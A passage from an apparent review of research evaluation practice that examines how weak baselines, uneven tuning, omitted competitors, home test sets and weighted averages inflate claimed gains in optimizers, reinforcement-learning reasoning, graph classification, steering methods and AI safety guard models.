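*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports that settings, code and random seeds make baselines hard to reproduce in reinforcement learning. It recommends publishing every setting for both the baselines and the new method. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) could reproduce 12 neural recommendation methods from papers published between 2015 and 2018, and simple methods could outperform 11 of them (*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*). *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) similarly re-examines metric learning, in which models learn to measure how alike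 two items are.

### Claimed speed-ups in training

The problem has continued in research on language models. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for updating a model's parameters. Developers of many newer optimizers report that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced many of the larger claims to a weak baseline. Several papers had run AdamW with settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements.

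Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers and compared them. They started from settings similar to those in each optimizer's original paper, changed one setting at a time, and kept a change if it reduced the model's error (its loss) by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. In one of the searches for AdamW, a longer warm-up phase reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch size then reduced it to 3.263.

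They measured speed by the amount of training data needed:

speed-up = (data AdamW needs to reach a given loss) / (data the other optimizer needs)

No optimizer had a speed-up over AdamW above 1.4 on models with up to about 500 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the three best alternatives had speed-ups of only about 1.1. In the longest runs at that size, AdamW averaged 67.2 on ten tests of general ability, and Muon, a leading newer optimizer, averaged 67.0. The developers of Soap, another leading optimizer, had tuned their AdamW baseline in a separate search, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

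Giving every optimizer identical settings would also have been unfair. Weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimizer. Researchers who copy their own method's settings to a baseline can therefore weaken the baseline while appearing to treat both equally.

The results for the largest models are less certain. A full search for the best settings at that size would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted them from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, where it came within 0.003 of the best loss, so the other optimizers' settings may have been slightly worse than the best ones. Semenov and colleagues benchmarked optimizers at about the same time and ranked Mars above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute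 this mostly to the smaller batches Semenov and colleagues used, and partly to differences in tuning.

### Weak starting scores in reinforcement learning

In many recent papers, researchers train an existing language model further with reinforcement learning and report how much better it becomes at mathematics. The baseline is the model before this training, so its developers have already tuned it. The researchers only have to run it properly, but this is harder than it sounds.

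In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) showed that changing a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, moved scores on small mathematics tests by up to 15 points. Scores also fell when the team cut answers off too early or left out the chat template, the format in which the model expects a question. They advise researchers to tune the temperature and a related setting for each model, then keep both fixed across tasks.

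The team re-tested many published models in this way, using the same software and hardware. The table shows results for models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Each figure is the average percentage of problems solved over ten runs of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
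| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in those models, but they confirmed DeepScaleR's gains.

Reinforcement learning also clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model scored 64.3, and three versions that other teams trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5 and 79.4. The instruction-following version from the model's own developers scored 82.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that ordinary instruction training remains superior, with one exception. But that conclusion depends on the test, because on AIME 2024 the instruction-following version scored only 15.7, while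 two of the three reinforcement learning versions scored 28.0 and 30.7.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (Prabhu also co-wrote *A Sober Look*) used these measurements to check seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the figures in official releases and standardised tests. In most of the papers, the starting score was so far below those figures that the three researchers could not tell how much the training had improved the model. In several, the trained model scored lower than a correctly run starting model.

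One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, attracted attention for reporting large gains even from random rewards. Its starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was about 49. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3, and at least two other teams have reported about 64. The last column below recalculates the gains from the higher starting score.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over a starting score of 64.3 |
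|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Answers matching incorrect labels | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct format | 16.4 | about 1 |

In the reported figures, random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain from correct ones. With the higher starting score, they produce less than half of it, and rewarding the format produces almost no gain. This fits Chandak and colleagues' suggestion that some of the training mainly taught the model to give answers in the form the evaluation expected. A better prompt or program for reading the answers could do the same without training.

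The recalculation assumes that the trained models would score no higher under the better evaluation. They might, and if all scores rose by 15 points, the reported gains would be correct. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, the teams had not released their trained models. Their analysis shows that the papers' evidence is too weak to establish the size of the gains, not that the gains are absent. An ordinary mistake in running the baseline can inflate the reported gains even if nobody tuned the new method excessively, because training can correct that mistake for the new method alone.

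### Fifty trials for cheap baselines

Some claimed leads remain even when the baselines get a reasonable amount of tuning. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) examined methods that use large language models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These methods are expensive to run, and their developers usually report better accuracy than any earlier method.

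Podstawski took 24 tasks from three recent studies and ran four low-compute baselines on the same training, validation and test splits. Each baseline got 50 trials per tuning run, and Podstawski selected configurations using only validation scores. For each task, Podstawski compared the baselines with the highest average that the original study had reported for any method based on a language model.

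| Baseline | Median distance behind the best language-model method | Tasks where it was ahead or within 3 points | Tasks where the language-model method was significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 5.5 points | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 |
| Word counts shared between linked items | 3.0 points | 12 of 24 | 16 of 22 |
| Word counts, then correction using the labels of linked items (Correct & Smooth) | 2.3 points | 15 of 24 | 12 of 22 |
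| Small neural network on text features from an existing model | 2.8 points | 12 of 24 | 10 of 22 |

The last column has 22 tasks because one study reported no measure of variation for its two tasks. Many of the margins are small given how much more compute the language-model methods use, but several are not. On posts from Reddit, the best language-model method beat Correct & Smooth by almost 11 points. On a set of Amazon products, three of the four low-compute baselines beat the best language-model method, with the small neural network ahead by 5.4 points.

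Podstawski fixed each baseline before the final comparison instead of picking the best of the four for each task. Picking the best would have reduced the median distance from 2.3 points to about 1.3. The published figures benefited from this kind of selection, since each was the highest score among several methods on the test set. Podstawski discloses adding the fixed-baseline rule after seeing interim results.

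The released code for one of the three studies chose some settings by their average score on the test set. Podstawski reproduced this procedure with three simpler models on five data sets. Choosing settings this way raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and by 0.91 at most. The effect might be larger for the full method, but a gain of this size would not explain most of the leads in the table above.

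Much larger differences came from the way teams had set up their baselines. One paper reported a score of 94.2 for GraphGPT, and another reported 81.8 on the same data split. A third paper reported 48.4 for a standard graph network on a well-known task, although the network's developers had reported 81.5 with the same number of labelled examples. The input features differed, and other details may have differed too, so neither comparison proves an error. But anyone who beats a baseline by a few points should check that the baseline's score is close to what others have obtained.

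### Tuning in guard model papers

Comparisons of guard models have the same imbalance, but it is harder to count. Authors who run a released guard benefit from all the tuning its developers did before releasing it. WildGuard's developers, for example, had tuned it before Hoover and colleagues tested it for the DynaGuard paper, but they did so for their own purposes, which may not match the new test.

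Hoover and colleagues tuned DynaGuard in two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, they searched over three learning rates, three batch sizes and three mixtures of ordinary safety data and data from their own DynaBench. For reinforcement learning, they searched over three learning rates, five batch sizes and three numbers of attempts per problem. Complete grids would contain 27 and 45 combinations for each of the three model sizes, but they do not report the number of runs. They also tested several lengths of training and stopped when the overall validation score levelled off, because more training would have improved results on DynaBench but worsened them on the ordinary safety data.

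The rival guards each got one main configuration, except GuardReasoner, which got two. The team used the text-generation settings recommended by each model's developers, or common defaults if there were none, and reports no search for better settings.

Hoover and colleagues chose DynaGuard's settings using part of the training data rather than the test set, so chance should have done little to inflate its test results. Tuning could still have improved the model considerably. In one experiment with a four-billion-parameter model, doubling the fine-tuning data from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised F1 on DynaBench from 66.7 to 71.8 but lowered it on WildGuardTest from 77.2 to 74.5. The DynaBench gain from this one change is larger than the three-point gap there between the largest DynaGuard and GPT-4o-mini.

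On the six ordinary safety sets, the largest DynaGuard averaged 81.1, compared with 81.5 for GuardReasoner and 80.0 for WildGuard. Extra tuning could account for DynaGuard's small lead over WildGuard. On DynaBench, DynaGuard beat WildGuard by 52 points, a gap that a search over prompts and generation settings would be very unlikely to close.

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the final GuardReasoner model, using different methods to collect difficult examples, and kept the one that performed better in their experiments. If they chose it using the test sets, this would have given the model a small advantage. Choosing the better of two equally good versions adds 0.56 standard deviations on average, so even if scores had a standard deviation of one point, the choice would add only about half a point. The largest GuardReasoner leads WildGuard by 3.1 points on prompts, so this choice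 cannot explain most of the lead.

Six of the older guards in the prompt comparison have the same scores as in the earlier WildGuard paper, so they apparently got no new tuning. But Liu and colleagues made an extra effort for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the strongest competitors, by running them both with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Average F1 on prompts, plain | With step-by-step reasoning |
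|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | – | 81.1 |

The second prompt hardly changed GPT-4's score, but it raised GPT-4o's by eight points and reduced GuardReasoner's lead over GPT-4o from 11.1 points to 3.1. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o with the second prompt in the paper's main claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each have only one row in the table, so another prompt might have raised their scores of 54.3 and 72.7.

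Training is expensive, which is a good reason not to retrain every competitor but a weaker reason to run a released guard model in only one configuration. Testing 50 combinations of prompt and generation settings on a validation set the size of WildGuardTest (1,756 prompts) would take about 88,000 short classifications and no training. The searches that papers report for competitors tend to be much smaller, such as the six cut-offs that Inan and colleagues tried for Azure.

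Effort also matters in tests against attackers. Defences that developers tested only against fixed attacks have often scored worse against attackers who adapt to the defence.

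## Which competitors are included and which are left out

Authors also decide which competitors appear in the table at all. The main claim of a comparison is usually the new tool's lead over its best rival:

lead = score of the new tool − highest score among the rivals in the table

A tool's lead over the best competitor in a comparison grows when the strongest competitor is left out, but doesn't change when a weak one is added. A paper can leave out a strong competitor by testing only an older version of it, reporting it only in an appendix, or never trying a simple method that would have done well. No paper can test everything, and hosted models change every few months, so an omission is not always a fault.

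### Older and smaller versions of rivals

Hoover and colleagues compared DynaGuard with one hosted general model, GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in July 2024. The largest DynaGuard beat it by three points on DynaBench. The paper's abstract calls DynaGuard "competitive with frontier reasoning models" on free-form policies, but the results tables contain no frontier reasoning model. The abstract of the 2026 conference version repeats the claim. On the models' release page, the University of Maryland and Capital One count GPT-4o-mini among the "strong generalist models".

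The delay between experiment and publication partly explains this. Hoover and colleagues posted the paper in September 2025, but an earlier version, *Dynamic Guardian Models*, was already on the programme of a 2025 machine learning conference, so some experiments are probably older. Still, the team had access to stronger models, since it used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to label its training data. Running either on the 543 test conversations would have cost little compared with the labelling.

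Two later papers, *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) and *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer general models on DynaBench. Each paper also introduces its own guard. The table shows F1 scores from all three teams.

| Model | Hoover and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 81.3 | 76.9 |
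| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 75.3 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 73.1 | 77.3 | – |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | – | 3.7 | 70.4 |
| AdaGuard (8B) | – | 76.1 | – |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | – | – | 74.9 |

GPT-5.2 beats the larger DynaGuard by four points in one paper and the smaller one by 1.4 points in the other. "Competitive" is therefore a reasonable description of DynaGuard, though the evidence came a year later and from other teams. Hoover and colleagues could not have included GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. It was about nine months old when the AdaGuard paper appeared, and newer models might have scored higher.

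Papers that include the same competitor may not run it the same way, as the Qwen3Guard row shows. The model scored 3.7 in one paper and 70.4 in the other on the same benchmark, so the two teams must have configured it very differently. Feng and colleagues supplied the policy as context but kept Qwen3Guard's fixed categories of harm.

Model size can also be unclear. Pham and colleagues name the eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard as a baseline in their text, but their table lists the four-billion-parameter version. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the larger model scored 5.3 points higher. If the table is right, the comparison leaves out the strongest DynaGuard, which might have come first on DynaBench.

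Researchers sometimes have a good reason to compare against an old version of a model. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuard-4B, which checks whether a web agent's recorded actions break a given rule. Its "frontier" competitors include Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was well over a year old when the paper was first posted in October 2025. Wen, Mo and colleagues used the older model because, according to a footnote, Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically blocked the outputs for this task. The substitution is reasonable, but a row marking Gemini 2.5 Pro as "blocked" would also have been useful to anyone considering it as a guard.

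A newer version of a model isn't always a stronger competitor. On PolicyGuard's benchmark, Wen, Mo and colleagues measured an F1 of 86.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, while Pham and colleagues measured 63.0 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both teams report 87.6 for PolicyGuard-4B, which suggests they used the same test data. Claude's 24-point drop is more likely due to differences in the prompt, or in how the teams read its answers, than to a worse model.

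### Strong rivals in an appendix

AdaGuard judges an agent's actions against a policy of up to 100 rules and names the rules the agent broke. Feng and colleagues tested it on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, a set of 1,000 examples they built. Their main tables include only models they ran on their own hardware. An appendix gives the results for three hosted models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a decision model called Jev. "Exact" in the table below is the percentage of examples where a model named exactly the right set of broken rules.

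| Model | Place in the paper | AdaptiveSafety, F1 | AdaptiveSafety, exact | DynaBench, F1 | DynaBench, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (8B) | Main tables | 88.7 | 77.1 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | Main table | 67.0 | – | 77.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Appendix | 79.7 | 52.7 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| Jev | Appendix | 83.4 | 57.6 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Appendix | 70.1 | 61.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |

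AdaGuard was trained on AdaptiveSafety's training examples and clearly wins on that benchmark. On DynaBench, all three hosted models beat it by about five points of F1 and by 10 to 12 points on exact answers. The main table leaves out the hosted models, so it shows AdaGuard trailing only DynaGuard on DynaBench, by 1.3 points.

Feng and colleagues disclose in the main text that DynaGuard is stronger than AdaGuard on DynaBench and that the hosted models are covered in the appendix. In the appendix, they write that GPT-5.2 and Jev also beat AdaGuard on DynaBench. But their main text compares AdaGuard's scores with the hosted models' only on AdaptiveSafety, where AdaGuard wins, so a reader who skips the appendix would not learn that the result reverses on DynaBench.

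There are good reasons to list hosted models separately. A hospital that cannot send its records to an outside company cannot use GPT-5.2, however well it scores. The test conditions also differed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini could write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, and AdaGuard only 512. Other conditions favoured AdaGuard, which had trained on the answer format. On AdaptiveSafety, 103 of Gemini's 1,000 answers failed a format check and counted as errors, and the check rejected even a correct list of rules if it was in the wrong order. Gemini was right on 72.1% of all examples and 80.4% of those where its answer passed the check. AdaGuard was right on 89.5% of all examples.

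Pham and colleagues include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their main table, although GPT-5.2 beats UniGuard on all three of the new tests. The gap is 0.1 points on ATBench (a set of agent records), 2.0 on DynaBench and 17.0 on PolicyGuard's benchmark. They describe UniGuard, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, as competitive with these much larger models. That description is fair for the first two tests but generous for PolicyGuard's benchmark, and readers can check it against the scores in the main table.

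### Simple methods against sparse autoencoders

The most awkward competitor to leave out is a method that works and needs few resources. Research on steering language models is one example. Steering means changing what a model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It can make a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance. One popular steering tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into thousands of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. The obvious alternative is to ask the model to mention the bridge.

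*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For detection, a method had to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. AUROC measures this as the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

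One of the simple methods, difference-in-means, takes a single subtraction:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

One detects the concept by taking the dot product h · w, where h is a new activation, and steers by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. A linear probe also uses a single direction w, but learns it by training a classifier.

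| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

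Prompting steered more than five times as well as the autoencoders by this score, and beat Wu and colleagues' own method. For detection, even counting words beat the standard autoencoder. A language model wrote the texts that contain each concept, and they evidently include telltale words, so a detection score of 0.93 on this test is less impressive than it looks.

The comparison put the standard autoencoder at a disadvantage because it relied on automatically written descriptions of its features, while the probe and difference-in-means learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the best feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the detection gap came from poor descriptions, but steering did not improve. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also compares autoencoders with ordinary probes, on many classification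 data sets.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that better descriptions do improve steering. They matched features of the larger Gemma model to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, the autoencoders came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites but still trailed prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is decent evidence that AxBench underrated autoencoders, but weaker evidence that autoencoders match LoRA. They kept the concepts that the autoencoder represented best, whereas AxBench drew its concepts from a general list. They copied the LoRA score from AxBench, so it was measured on the old concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the new ones are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher too. Jørgensen and Hansen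 also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but AxBench states that the strength was chosen separately for each concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This objection matters if the aim is to understand the model's internals, since autoencoders may be useful for that even if they steer badly, but not if the aim is only to control what the model writes.

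### Prompted models and probes as rivals to guards

Depending on the task, a general model with a plain prompt can outperform any older guard. On DynaBench, GPT-4o-mini scored 19 points higher than the best older guard in Hoover and colleagues' table. On the six ordinary safety sets, however, GPT-4o-mini averaged 76.9, three to five points below WildGuard and GuardReasoner. A paper about a new task therefore needs to include general models in its table.

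Wen, Mo and colleagues tested seven older guards on PolicyGuard's benchmark, and none had an F1 above 59.6. Three versions of Llama Guard scored between 59.5 and 59.6, almost exactly what a guard would get by flagging every record, since 42.4% of the records contain a violation. Beating these seven models is therefore no achievement. The stronger competitors were prompted general models such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3.

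Linear probes are another plausible competitor. A probe reads activations that the chatbot has to compute anyway, so running it adds almost no computation. Yet the DynaGuard, PolicyGuard, AdaGuard and UniGuard papers report no scores for one. Hoover and colleagues list small text classifiers as fast and able to run locally in a table of desirable features, but give no scores for them either. Feng and colleagues included Laya, a model that returns a probability for each rule instead of writing an answer. However, its software cut off part of the input in every AdaptiveSafety example, and they warn that its scores don't show what it could do with the full text.

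A probe might do badly at these tasks. It needs labelled examples, so a company with its own 50 rules might have to collect examples for each one. It also needs access to the chatbot's activations, which hosted services rarely provide. The AxBench concepts were also easy to spot from single words. It is not yet known whether a probe could compete with a dedicated guard on ordinary harms, but testing this would take little work.

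### Accuracy, delay and price in one table

The usual defence of a small guard is that it doesn't have to beat a large general model, because it is faster and cheaper. Hoover and colleagues make this argument for DynaGuard, but report no running times or prices. Wen, Mo and colleagues measured delay and computing as well as accuracy, so the argument can be checked. The table below is theirs except for the last column, which is an illustration that assumes a rent of $3 an hour per graphics processor, one check at a time, and two processors for the largest model.

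| Model | F1 | Delay per check | Computing per check (trillion operations) | Rent per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6 | 22.5 ms | 2.6 | $19 |
| Gemma 3 (12B), prompted | 87.7 | 51.3 ms | 7.9 | $43 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), prompted | 88.8 | 305 ms | 45.7 | $508 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 86.8 | 1,238 ms | Unknown | Provider's fees |
| Qwen3 (4B), prompted | 53.5 | 25.6 ms | – | $21 |

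PolicyGuard's F1 score is 1.2 points below Llama 3.3's and level with Gemma 3's, although Wen, Mo and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms strong baselines. PolicyGuard was also trained on about four fifths of the benchmark, while the competitors were only prompted. But it needs a third of Gemma's computing and a small fraction of Llama's, and the training clearly worked, because Qwen3, the model it started from, scores 34 points lower.

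A buyer can ignore any model that another model matches or beats on every measure. On F1 and delay, this rules out Claude and Qwen3, which are slower and have lower F1 scores than PolicyGuard. Any of the other three is a defensible choice, depending on how much delay the buyer will accept for a higher F1.

Wen, Mo and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score:

efficiency-adjusted F1 = F1 × 1,000 / delay in milliseconds

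with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. PolicyGuard gets 38.9, Gemma 17.1 and Llama 2.9. The trouble is that halving the delay counts as much as doubling F1. By this formula, the untrained Qwen3 would get 20.9 and beat Gemma, despite missing far more violations. A program that flagged every record in one millisecond without reading it would get about 595. Separate columns avoid this problem.

How much the delay matters depends on what the guard is protecting. In Wen, Mo and colleagues' simulation, a web agent took 2.86 seconds per action and PolicyGuard added 0.027 seconds, or about 1%. At the delays in the table, Gemma would have added 2% and Llama 11%. In this setting, PolicyGuard's speed is a real advantage over Llama but hardly one over Gemma.

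Delays also depend on the setup used to run each model. The four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 70.8 milliseconds per check, longer than the version three times its size, so something other than size must have slowed it down. Reported delays need the same supporting details as reported scores, such as the hardware, the number of checks run at once and the length of the answers.

The small guard's price advantage depends on volume. At $3 an hour, one processor costs $2,160 a month whether or not anyone uses it. If a hosted model cost $1 per thousand checks, also an invented figure, the small guard would be cheaper only above about 2.2 million checks a month. A company with 100,000 checks a month would pay $100 for the hosted model.

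## Test sets, labels and averages

After selecting the competitors, researchers choose the test sets, accept or correct the labels, and combine the scores into an average. Each of these steps can change which tool ranks first.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method can look superior because it happens to suit the tests its field uses. To measure the effect, they re-ranked methods using published scores on different selections of tasks.

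One experiment used the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six models came first on at least one of these selections. Nearly 60 of the 70 selections produced different orders for the top three or top five. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores were probably close and their ranking easy to change.

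The team found similar instability elsewhere. On the Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any single task. In two of the four cases listed, leaving out one task produced a new winner. For a set of 19 image tasks, the team compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

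The correlation between a single task and the overall score averaged about 0.60, so the two ranked about one pair of models in five in opposite orders. Some tasks correlated negatively with the overall score.

A model may really be better at one task and worse at another, so these results don't mean that rankings are arbitrary. A user who knows which task matters can look at that column. It is a problem when authors treat an average over one selection of tasks as a measure of general quality.

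Dehghani and colleagues also explain that reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks, so later authors adopt them whether or not they suit the problem. In fields without standard benchmarks, researchers may choose test conditions that favour their model, possibly without noticing. Guard papers fall in between, since most use the same core list but add or drop a few sets.

Their proposals include written guidelines for using each benchmark, limits on tuning budgets, tests of statistical significance, and benchmarks that change over time. They also want reviewers to treat benchmark scores as a sanity check instead of demanding first place. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) instead looks for small selections of data sets that preserve the ranking on a larger collection. This saves computing, but it also preserves any bias in the larger collection.

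The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the scores needed to repeat the SuperGLUE calculation for guard models. There are 35 ways to choose four of its seven English prompt sets. The table shows how many of these choices give each tool the highest average, with the two modes of the largest Qwen3Guard treated as separate tools.

| Tool | Selections on which it comes first |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 16 |
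| PolyGuard | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 6 |
| NemoGuard | 1 |
| WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma (9B) | 0 |

Loose mode wins nine of the ten test set selections that include both ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode wins all five that include neither. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have the most permissive labels, so the choice of test sets here largely determines how strict a guard should be to score well.

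### Tests from a tool's own developers

Developers often release a new test set with a new guard. They may have a good reason, such as a type of harm that older sets don't cover. But the test set then follows the same policy as the guard and often comes from the same source as the guard's training data.

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on its own test set, on a competitor's test set, and on ToxicChat, which neither tool's developers had used for training. The scores are AUPRC and are comparable only within a row, because the share of harmful prompts differs between test sets.

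| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own test prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 |

Llama Guard leads by 0.181 on its own test set, trails by 0.009 on OpenAI's and leads by 0.038 on ToxicChat. On the last two, its prompt included each set's categories, which gave it some advantage.

The home test closely matched the training data because the team collected and labelled one pool of examples, then randomly assigned three quarters to training and one quarter to testing. In the whole pool, 69% of the harmful prompts concern criminal planning, guns or controlled substances, topics with no clear counterpart among the eleven categories of OpenAI's service. Inan and colleagues acknowledged this. They presented the home result as a measure of what their approach can achieve under its own policy, and used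 the public sets to test how well it adapts.

The effect of a home test set is harder to see when its score is part of an average. The table shows how three published leads change when the home test set is left out.

| Comparison | Home test set | Lead with it | Lead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8B) over GuardReasoner (8B), responses | DynaBench | 8.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) over PolyGuard, Chinese prompts | PolST | 16.7 | 4.9 |
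| Qwen3Guard (8B) over WildGuard, English responses | Think | 4.0 | 2.5 |

In the first row, Hoover and colleagues report a safety average of 81.5 for GuardReasoner and 81.1 for DynaGuard. Adding DynaBench puts DynaGuard ahead, 79.7 to 71.6. These averages can be reproduced only by leaving out the BeaverTails column, so the safety average apparently covers five of the six sets in the table. With BeaverTails included, GuardReasoner still leads on safety, 82.5 to 81.7, and DynaGuard still leads once DynaBench is added, 80.4 to 73.8.

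The ranking reverses so easily because GuardReasoner scores 22.0 on DynaBench and DynaGuard scores 73.1. GuardReasoner would stay ahead only if DynaBench counted for less than 2% of the average. It does much better on DynaBench without its written reasoning. But even if each test set used GuardReasoner's better mode, as the Qwen Team chose for its own guard, it would average 76.5, below DynaGuard's published 79.7.

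The paper is right to include DynaBench, and the rules in its test set do not appear in the training set. But the combined average is a poor guide for buyers, because those with custom rules should look mainly at the DynaBench column and those who want protection against ordinary harms should ignore it.

PolST, in the second row, is an in-house set of 1,412 prompts on politically sensitive topics. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on it, PolyGuard 48.3 and NemoGuard 5.7. Political misinformation is one of the categories in Qwen3Guard's policy, so a low score on PolST may mean that a rival's developers did not design it to flag such material. "Think", in the third row, contains reasoning and answers from reasoning models, labelled by the Qwen Team's annotators. It covers a gap in older tests and changes the lead much less than PolST does.

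WildGuard's developers introduced WildGuardTest alongside their training data but sensibly left it out of their average of 86.1, which covers only the five public prompt sets. Later teams have added WildGuardTest to their averages, which gives an advantage to WildGuard and every other guard trained on WildGuard's data.

### Weighted and plain averages

Liu and colleagues weight each test set by its number of examples. On prompts, their largest GuardReasoner averages 81.09 and WildGuard 77.99, a lead of 3.1 points. Weighting all six sets equally gives 86.9 and 86.6, which reduces the lead to about 0.3 points. The table breaks both leads down by test set.

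| Test set | Weight by size | GuardReasoner's lead | Contribution to weighted lead | Contribution to plain lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.8% | 7.99 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| WildGuardTest | 25.1% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 24.0% | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Aegis | 5.1% | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| HarmBench | 3.4% | −7.04 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
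| All six | 100% | – | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Two test sets, ToxicChat and HarmBench, account for nearly all of the change. GuardReasoner is eight points better on ToxicChat and seven points worse on HarmBench. These differences almost cancel out in a plain average, but weighting by size gives ToxicChat twelve times as much influence as HarmBench. The three-billion-parameter GuardReasoner is 2.8 points ahead of WildGuard in the weighted average and level with it in the plain one.

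Larger sets give more precise scores, and weighting by size stops a handful of examples from deciding the result. In the plain average, HarmBench lowers GuardReasoner's score by 1.2 points relative to WildGuard's because GuardReasoner caught 203 of the 239 harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 234, a difference of only 31 prompts. But ToxicChat's large weight reflects how many examples its creators labeled, not how much its content matters to a user. The weighted average is also not the same as the F1 on all the sets combined, because F1 is not an average over individual examples.

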